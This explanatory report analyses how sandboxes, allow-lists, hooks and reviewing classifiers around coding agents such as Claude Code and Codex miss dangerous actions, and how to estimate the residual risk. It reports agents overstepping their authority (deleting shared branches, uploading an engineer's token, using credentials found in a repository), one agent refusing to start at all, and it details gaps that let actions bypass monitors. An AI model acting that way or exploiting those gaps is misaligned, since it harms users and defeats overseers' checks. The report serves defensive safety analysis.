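# Estimating the risk that remains after sandboxes, allow-lists and hooks are stacked around coding agents

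## The controls around a coding agent and the risk they leave

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. People often run these agents on their own computers, where a command can reach anything the user's account can, including source code, passwords and company servers. A mistaken command may delete work or take down a live service, and a hijacked agent may send secrets to an attacker.

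A coding agent takes each action through a tool call, which is a request to the surrounding software to run a shell command, edit a file or fetch a web page. That software can check the request before carrying it out, usually through several controls in a row, some automatic and some human. Each of these controls, or layers, lets some dangerous actions through. Residual risk is the expected frequency and severity of harm with all the layers in force. Nobody can measure it directly, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate its components separately.

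### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes Claude Code's automatic reviewer, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user authorised, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also misjudge how far an action reaches, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The fourth reason is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

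The cause of a dangerous action matters to an estimate because a layer's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, may differ considerably between overeagerness and injection. An overeager action looks like ordinary problem-solving taken one step too far. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a live database. None of these incidents involved an attacker, whereas an injection is written by one, who can revise it if it fails. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the causes it had examples of.

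### One tool call through Claude Code

In another case adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In Claude Code, hooks check such a command first. A hook is a script that runs at a fixed point, here just before the tool call, though Anthropic's *Hooks reference* also counts calls to web services and other models as hooks. The hook receives the full command and can deny it, force a permission prompt or pass it on. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a hook's denial holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but its approval cannot override a rule that forbids the call. On some personal set-ups, an installed add-on can still overrule both. A scripted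 hook checks only for what its author foresaw, so if nobody thought of bulk branch deletion, the command goes on to the rules.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule compares a pattern with the text of the command, so it misses the same program when the agent calls it in another form. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a file doesn't stop a script from opening it. The allow rules make up the allow-list, whose commands run without further checks. Claude Code also approves most read-only actions without asking. In auto mode, it does the same for most edits inside the project folder, since a developer can review those edits later through version control.

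The branch deletion fits none of these exemptions, so it goes to a judge set by the permission mode. In Manual mode the judge is the user, who sees the command with a short description. Users know best what they meant by "old branches", but they may not know what the pattern matches. They may also have stopped reading the prompts, since by Anthropic's count they accept 93% of them. If they choose to approve and not be asked again, the choice is saved as an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository, so a hurried click can remove later checks as well.

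In auto mode, the usual starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second model called an action classifier replaces the user in allowing or blocking proposed calls. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. The software strips out the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned. The agent therefore cannot argue the classifier into an approval, and hostile text in a web page never reaches the classifier directly. But without the missing text, the classifier cannot trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the missing text, performance on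 its overeagerness test set fell.

A classifier following Anthropic's criteria should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. But the classifier sometimes misses such actions, and Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions. On entering auto mode, Claude Code also suspends broad allow rules, such as one that permits any shell command, because they would let the most damaging commands run without being checked by the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

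After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In Anthropic's original account, an unattended run ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action is refused but the run continues, so the agent can make further attempts, and the controls could miss any of them.

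Claude Code also has a control that acts before the agent proposes an action. A probe scans tool outputs and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection, but it doesn't block anything. When this works, the agent never attempts the dangerous action, so the probe reduces the number of attempts rather than improving the catch rate.

### What the sandbox limits

Hooks, rules, prompts and classifiers make harm less likely by stopping an action before it runs. A sandbox mainly restricts how far harm can spread, because the operating system limits which files and network addresses a process inside it can reach. Anthropic makes the same distinction, calling its classifier a per-action control rather than an isolation boundary.

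The sandbox has no access to the user's request, so if the developer has put the code server on the allow-list, an unwanted branch deletion goes through just as a wanted one would. Sometimes a sandbox prevents harm outright, as when a command tries to write outside the project folder and fails. Those cases should be counted with the other layers' catches. When the action runs but can reach only part of the machine, the sandbox reduces the severity of the harm.

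The Claude Code sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's file-editing tools, hooks or external tool servers. Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, they could also read nearly the whole computer by default, and their network traffic went through a proxy that checked the name of the destination but not the contents of encrypted connections.

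Those defaults show why file isolation and network isolation depend on each other for protection. A hijacked agent that can read almost everything can read the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and only the network limit stops it from sending them out. If the network were limited but the files were open, a command could change programs or settings that later commands rely on, and so gain wider access when those commands run. Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation alone, and Anthropic advises doing so only for work they trust not to escalate its own access. The documentation calls the two layers independent, which is true of their settings, but an estimate that gave each a separate miss rate would overstate their combined protection.

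The sandbox also depends on the layers before it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, and in auto mode that request goes to the classifier. If an allow rule matches the command, the rerun needs no approval, so one overly broad rule can bypass both the sandbox and the approval step. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

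Anthropic now claims less for sandboxing than it did at launch. *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the feature and reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, said that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated". The current documentation says that any set-up with network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage its code. The later wording fits the default settings better. Anthropic's cloud version does more to limit severity. It keeps the user's code-server credentials outside the sandbox, and a separate proxy checks, among other things, that the agent pushes changes only to the branch set for the task.

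### The same parts in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines a sandbox mode, which determines what it can technically do, with an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, identifies four layers in the July 2026 version of Codex. The first is a set of execution rules that match the first words of a command and return allow, prompt or forbidden. The second is hooks, whose event names are taken almost word for word from Claude Code. The third is Guardian, a separate model session that reviews commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. The fourth is the operating-system sandbox.

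Codex uses these controls differently. Its sandbox is on from the start, with the network off and writes confined to the workspace, and commands within those limits usually run without review. Approval is needed mainly when the agent asks to go beyond them. These requests go to the user by default, or to Guardian if the Auto-review setting is on.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox that the reviewer never sees.

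Guardian also reads more than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Guardian sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the model's hidden reasoning. This lets it check where a job name came from, but it also means that it reads text an attacker may have written. Anthropic found that fuller transcripts hurt its own classifier, but that finding may not apply to Codex, where the model and its instructions are different. If the review hits an error or times out, Codex does not run the action.

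Many agents have fewer layers than these two. Five of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined have no built-in sandbox. The developers of Pi, one of the five, defend leaving it out by arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Any estimate of residual risk therefore applies only to one product in one configuration.

### Putting the parts into one estimate

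For a given period of use, the estimate is a product of three quantities:

residual risk = exposure × joint miss rate × severity

Exposure is how often the agent attempts dangerous actions in that period. The joint miss rate is the share of those attempts that every layer lets through, and severity is the average harm done by each one that gets through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents make 1,000 dangerous attempts a year, the joint miss rate is 1%, and each harmful action costs $5,000 on average to put right. Ten harmful actions would then get through each year, for an expected loss of $50,000. A sandbox that halved the average cost would reduce that loss as much as a classifier that halved the misses, but it would leave ten incidents a year instead of five. The average can also mislead, because nine trivial accidents and one ruined customer database may cost as much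 in total as ten moderate accidents.

The 1% has to hold for all attempts, including any that a layer never examines. Coverage is the share of actions that a layer examines. In a variant of the example with 1,000 invented attempts, the only layer is a classifier that misses 1% of the dangerous actions it examines. An allow rule or an automatic approval lets 100 attempts bypass the classifier. All 100 succeed, along with 9 of the remaining 900, which makes 109 harmful actions and a joint miss rate of 10.9%. Even a perfect classifier would reduce the total only to 100.

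The relevant measure is the share of *dangerous* actions that the controls cover. OpenAI's reviewer examined 7.2% of all actions in the snapshot. Much of the rest was probably harmless editing and testing, but the counts do not show how many of the unexamined actions were dangerous. The joint miss rate also depends on the mix of causes behind dangerous actions. If a team starts letting its agent read public web pages, it will probably face more injection attempts, and its joint miss rate can change even if its controls stay the same.

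The evidence for these quantities is uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI publish miss rates for their automatic reviewers. Multiplying such rates gives the joint miss rate only if the layers fail independently, so a proper estimate requires testing several layers on the same actions. Product documentation and logs can provide coverage, at least for actions as a whole. Data on exposure is much harder to find. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many sessions were searched. Retries also complicate the count, because one bad idea can lead to several attempts. Recorded incidents provide some evidence of severity, but Anthropic's account of its three incidents does not include the losses they caused.

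## What each automatic control misses on its own

Published miss rates for the same layer can differ widely. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's action classifier, and in April independent testers of auto mode measured 81%. Most of the difference comes from which actions the testers chose and how they decided which were dangerous.

### Anthropic's test of its own classifier

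Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on the 52 real overeager actions mentioned earlier and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. Many of the synthetic attempts were disguised.

The classifier works in two stages. First, the model reads the transcript and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Any action it allows runs immediately. If the verdict is to block, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.

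| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can cancel the first stage's blocks but never add its own, so it can only lower false alarms and raise misses. On its own, the first stage would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls. The second stage released all but about 40 of them. It also released roughly one in nine of the overeager actions and one in 25 of the leaks that the first stage had caught.

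In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of a branch. Approving one action also does not approve the next one like it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A classifier given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The synthetic leaks were probably easier to catch because few user requests could be mistaken for permission to send credentials to a stranger.

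The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, so one action more or less would move it by about two percentage points. The sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this same set, which tends to make results better than they would be on new cases.

The classifier has changed since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Both rates include attacks that Anthropic had seen and attacks that it hadn't. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version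 had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. In a separate test with planted dangerous commands, the classifier missed 11%.

### A stress test built on vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code in auto mode on 128 maintenance requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests differed in how directly they were phrased, how many items they could cover and how much was at stake. For each request, an answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change. The simulated systems also held similar items that were off limits, such as another user's job with nearly the same name.

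The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. According to the answer key, 142 of them were out of bounds, and auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. Agents safely finished 32.8% of tasks in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off, so auto mode made little difference on this workload.

Part of the 81% end-to-end miss rate comes from actions the classifier never checked. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which skipped the classifier, and the 51 of these that were out of bounds all went through. The classifier checked the other 160 actions and allowed 64 of the 91 that were out of bounds (70%). Even with a perfect classifier, the 51 unchecked edits would still have gone through, leaving an end-to-end miss rate of 36%.

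How much this gap matters depends on where a team keeps the things an agent could damage. In the file-removal tasks, the records of the simulated storage were inside the project folder, and those tasks produced 78 of the 115 misses. Across the other three kinds of task, the miss rate was 64%. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is that edits can be reviewed later through version control. This works for source code but offers less protection when an edit takes effect immediately on a live system. The exemption was still in place after the stress test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of approval systems, notes it in Claude Code version 2.1.288.

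### Why 17% and 70% can both be right

Coverage explains the step from 70% to 81%, but not the larger gap between 17% and 70%. Some of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions had already seemed wrong to an employee or a reviewer, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For this reason, they caution against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's.

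Labelling probably matters more. Ji and colleagues had a Claude Opus model apply the answer key to each action, and a human who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the 81% by less than two points, so the model's errors are a minor issue. A follow-up in November found that the answer key itself is a bigger one.

In that follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same 128 tasks. The automatic reviewers missed 54% of out-of-bounds actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent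 to remove old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key permitted removing only the files that belonged to that user. A reviewer could not have learned this from its input, so counting its approval as a miss measures the vagueness of the request as much as the quality of the reviewer.

The reviewers had so little information that they could barely distinguish out-of-bounds actions from permitted ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-bounds actions and 10% of the permitted ones, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant in any of the three products.

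Yang and colleagues then added a short statement to each request that gave limits, such as the owner and the environment it covered, and resubmitted the recorded actions. Miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. False alarms also fell, to 2% or 3%.

Other remedies helped less without that statement. A stronger reviewing model did not reduce the number of actions that Codex and Qwen Code missed. In Claude Code, a stronger model cut misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

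Yang and colleagues also tried showing the reviewer what the agent's tools had returned. Across nine models in a common set-up, this left the average miss rate at about 60% when the request was vague, but cut it from 9% to 2% when the limits were explicit. Anthropic's earlier finding that fuller transcripts hurt its classifier may therefore depend partly on how clearly the requests in its test set were worded.

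Explicit limits did not remove every miss. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it approved 16 of 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorised but only medium in risk. Decisions also varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer, given the original vague requests, missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-bounds actions on three passes.

A team that gives its agent one-line requests on shared systems therefore has little reason to use 17% in its estimate, and a team that writes down what the agent may touch has little reason to use 81%. The second team shouldn't count on 8% either, because Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so those statements were complete and correct, which real instructions seldom are.

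### Allow-lists and sandboxes against a hijacked agent

Allow-lists and sandboxes don't try to judge what a user meant, so they are tested differently. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks against several sets of controls, assuming that the attacker already had full control of the agent. After each attack, a program checked whether it had succeeded, for instance by looking for stolen data in a server's log. With no controls, all 74 attacks succeeded.

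An allow-list like those coding agents use by default stopped 8 attacks. Adding a command sandbox raised the total to 18. Commey did not test the sandbox without the allow-list, so the number of attacks it would stop on its own is unknown.

Of the ten extra attacks stopped by adding the sandbox, four were on the file system and six were through running programs. With or without the sandbox, the allow-list stopped only one of the nine network attacks and none of the eight attacks whose harm came after the session, when another tool used a file the agent had left behind. Both set-ups also failed to stop any of the other 21 attacks, which targeted request authentication, approvals or the agent's own process. Neither control was meant to protect those areas. Excluding these 21, the combination stopped 18 of 53 attacks, or about a third.

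The totals depend on how Commey put the collection together. Commey collected the 74 attacks to test a new confinement system, which blocked 58, held 14 for a person to review and let 2 succeed. A collection made for that purpose will naturally contain many attacks that older controls miss. It also doesn't reflect how often each kind of attack occurs, so 56 successes out of 74 is not the chance that the next real attack will succeed. Ten of the attacks are somewhat more realistic because they reproduce publicly disclosed incidents. The allow-list stopped none of those ten, and the combination stopped four. Commey also built the allow-list and sandbox for the experiment, modelling them on deployed ones, so the results are not direct measurements of Claude Code or Codex.

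The new system's two losses may understate its weaknesses. While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the system that the existing attacks had not revealed, and fixed them before the final evaluation. There may be others that no attack in the collection triggers.

### Turning one control on and off

Unlike a scripted attack, which always makes its attempt, a live agent may ignore a planted instruction and leave the control nothing to block. To account for this, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with a control on and with it off in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. Their October study tested nine security mechanisms in six coding agents over 2,500 runs. Each run gave the agent a legitimate task in an environment that also contained misleading material, such as documentation that presented a harmful step as routine. Programs then checked which parts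 of the task the agent had completed and which harmful effects had occurred. Attack success in this study is the share of harm checks that came out positive, so a single run can count more than once.

| Control | Attack success, control off | Attack success, control on | Task checks passed, control off | Task checks passed, control on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
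| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allow-list | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one agent) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Zhu and colleagues wrote separate tasks for each control, so these figures can't be used to rank the controls. The list of forbidden commands faced different attacks from the allow-list, and those attacks succeeded less often to begin with, so it was not necessarily the better control. All six agents also ran on the same model, GLM-5.2, so the results for Claude Code don't show how it performs when running on Claude.

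Results also differed widely between products, which the averages don't show. The allow-list reduced attack success from 100% to 23% in Claude Code, but only from 95% to 80% in Codex. Limits on file paths worked better in Codex, where attack success fell from 100% to zero, than in Claude Code, where it stayed at 97.5%. Controls with the same name probably cover different things in different products.

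Zhu and colleagues also compared automatic approval with having a separate model review the agents' permission requests. Attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time with automatic approval and 29.2% with the reviewer. Although the reviewing model and its criteria were the same for every agent, attack success with the reviewer ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex. The approval step was responsible for Qwen Code's zero, since attack success there rose to 90% when approval was automatic.

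### Gates, written rules and the agent's own restraint

Other zero results in the study had different causes. The open-source coding agent gptme triggered none of its 20 harm checks with read-only mode on or off, so its result is no evidence that the mode protected anything. The result may not reflect good judgment by the agent either, since gptme passed only 46% of its ordinary task checks with the mode off and may never have reached the harmful step. No attacks succeeded against Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, when the researchers marked its project folder as untrusted, because it refused to start in all 40 runs and completed none of the work.

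The average harm rate was 0.8% with either network isolation or read-only mode on. Without network isolation, more than half of the harm checks came out positive, compared with only 10 of 120 without read-only mode. Network isolation therefore prevented much more harm, while read-only mode had little to prevent. Testing only with the controls on would have made them look equally effective.

Another way to separate a control's effect from the agent's restraint is to log the agent's attempts. A log shows what the agent tried in that run, whereas the off condition in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* shows what it might have done. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) used such a log to compare an enforced gate with a written rules file, which many teams put in a repository and expect agents to obey. The gate was a filter between the agent and a simulated service. It used no language model, and it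 blocked and recorded any request on a fixed list of forbidden requests.

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model) worked through small repositories with permission prompts turned off. Each repository contained one of four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction or a recommendation to install an unknown package. Some runs had the rules file, some a neutral file of similar length and some no file. The gate was active in the 90 runs that combined one of the first three temptations with either the rules file or no file.

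No forbidden request reached the service in those 90 runs. According to the log, agents attempted forbidden requests in only 5 runs, all with OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. The agents attempted none in the other 85 runs, but in six of those the gate had removed the planted instruction from the service's reply before the agent could see it. Dhuri credits the gate for the fact that no forbidden request got through, and the agents for the low rate of attempts.

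The runs with the neutral file had no gate. A forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused it in 3 of those 7. No run had a gate for the package temptation. None of the 30 runs with the rules file or with no file added the package, and that result is due entirely to the agents' behavior.

In an estimate of residual risk, an agent's restraint lowers exposure and a gate lowers the joint miss rate. Using 0 out of 90 as the gate's miss rate and then multiplying it by the low rate of attempts would count the agents' restraint twice. The gate had no misses in the five runs with attempts, but five runs are far too few to estimate its miss rate precisely.

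It is still unclear whether the rules file improved the agents' restraint. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 2 of 45 gated runs with the file and 3 of 45 without it. Dhuri had planned to run both conditions without the gate as well, but reports that an error in the run script prevented this. The one hint of an effect comes from the destructive-shortcut tasks. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one. On ordinary coding tasks, the file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99% to 68%, because Codex applied one of the rules more strictly than the tests allowed for.

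The clarified requests in the study by Yang and colleagues had a stronger effect on what agents attempted. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in any of the 384 runs. That lowered exposure, but it also left the reviewers with nothing to catch, so the reruns gave no miss rate. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, had a similar problem with auto mode. The agent didn't always issue the call the researchers had asked for, so they could score the classifier only on the calls it did issue.

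None of these experiments gives a miss rate for hooks in general, because hooks differ too much. In *Shall We Approve?*, a whole approval system ran as a hook and was the only gate in Claude Code. A hook that compares each call with a fixed list would instead work much like Dhuri's gate. That gate could block the forbidden requests because Dhuri could list them in advance, so its results offer no evidence about boundaries that a team cannot write down beforehand.

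## Why multiplying miss rates can mislead

Suppose two controls check every tool call, and tests show that each one misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, multiplying the two rates correctly predicts that 1% of dangerous actions get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If harm requires all ten to fail at once, multiplication gives one failure in ten billion. This is the quantitative case for defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect protections instead of relying on one very good one.

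Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that the others miss. In the two-control example, the second control would have to miss 10% of the actions that the first missed. A published miss rate doesn't show whether it does, because the rate is an average over all the dangerous actions in a test. Dung and Mai consider the opposite extreme, in which all ten techniques fail on exactly the same occasions. The chance of failure is then one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

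### The exact formula for two layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of safeguards against harmful prompts, give a formula that covers both extremes and everything between them:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same actions, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The first term is the product of the miss rates, and the second corrects for dependence. The formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation for events that either happen or don't.

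For two layers that each miss 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Second layer's miss rate on actions the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If two layers each have a 10% miss rate and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 4.6%, which is 4.6 times the 1% that multiplication gives. The second layer is still worth having because it cuts the misses from 10% to 4.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through.

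The same correlation distorts the multiplied estimate more when the layers have lower miss rates. Two layers that each miss 1% have a joint miss rate of 0.01% if they are independent, but about 0.41% at a correlation of 0.4, roughly forty times higher.

The correlation ρ can also be low when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one does, because ρ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. If the stronger layer misses 2% of dangerous actions and the weaker one misses 20%, including that same 2%, the joint miss rate is 2%. The weaker layer then contributes nothing, yet ρ is only 0.29.

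The formula also assumes that both layers check the same action in parallel. In a real stack, layers run in sequence, and an earlier one can change what a later one receives. For example, when Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent may propose a different one. With three or more layers, the correlation between each pair does not determine the joint miss rate, because two stacks can have the same pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all the layers miss together.

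### One cause that disables several layers

Layers can fail together when a single condition defeats them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, an overly broad allow rule in Claude Code can bypass both the sandbox and the approval step. Anthropic describes another risk, which arises when an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent. The classifier that checks the subagent treats the first agent's instruction as the user's message, so the whole task looks authorised. If that instruction went beyond what the user wanted, every later check starts from the same false premise. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handoff, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's own request.

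The simplest way to put a number on common causes is the beta factor, which comes from reliability engineering. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the method. It splits a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. When the shared cause strikes, every component in the group fails. For two components, the chance that both fail is approximately

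((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With Q at 10% and β at 10%, two layers would fail together 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. The difference grows with the number of layers. Ten such layers would still fail together about 1% of the time, because adding layers does not reduce the shared part. Under independence, they would fail together one time in ten billion, as in Dung and Mai's example.

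The beta factor ignores causes that disable some of the components but not all. For that reason, nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models, though the NRC still considers it useful when data on common causes are scarce. The NRC's own models use the proportions of past failure events in which one, two or more components failed, estimated from a rolling fifteen-year record of plant failures. Coding agents have no record of that length, so a beta factor for their controls would have to be set largely by judgement.

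Using diverse equipment reduces common-cause failures but doesn't eliminate them. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, failures of the packing that seals the pump shaft affected both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps in the same backup system. The pumps had different power sources but similar packing. The NRC nevertheless advises its analysts not to model such shared parts explicitly, because the data are so limited that the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit. It asks them to treat the possible underestimate of risk as an uncertainty instead.

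### Cases that are hard for every layer

Two layers with no parts in common can still miss the same actions, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions, of which 800 are easy to recognise and 200 are hard. Each of two layers catches all the easy ones and independently misses a random half of the hard ones. Each layer therefore misses 100 actions, or 10%, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual joint rate is 5%, because both layers miss a quarter of the hard actions, which is 50. Multiplying gives too low a figure because every action the first layer misses is a hard one, and the second layer misses half of the hard actions, not 10% of them.

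Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They illustrated it with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The extra percentage point equals the variance of the chance of tails across the two conditions. Full independence therefore requires every case to be equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, since a few very hard cases may account for nearly all the failures.

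Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. In one illustration, a typical program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions had failed independently, five would have brought the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty varied, because they had almost no data. In some of their other illustrations, adding versions made the system less reliable. That happens because several wrong programs can outvote a correct one, so it doesn't apply to a stack in which any single layer can block an action.

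The theorem concerns the average over programs drawn at random from a population of programmers. A particular pair of programs can do better than that average, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may fail on entirely different inputs. A designer can therefore choose layers whose weaknesses differ.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in a journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They collected 27 programs that students had written from a single specification, nine from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To be accepted, each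 program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies about 126 if failures had been independent. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed together, so students having had the same teachers can't explain the joint failures.

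About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, yet the correlation between their failures is only about 0.4.

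Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs shared faults because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Testing may also have removed most of the one-off mistakes and left the common ones. They considered the specification an unlikely source of the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

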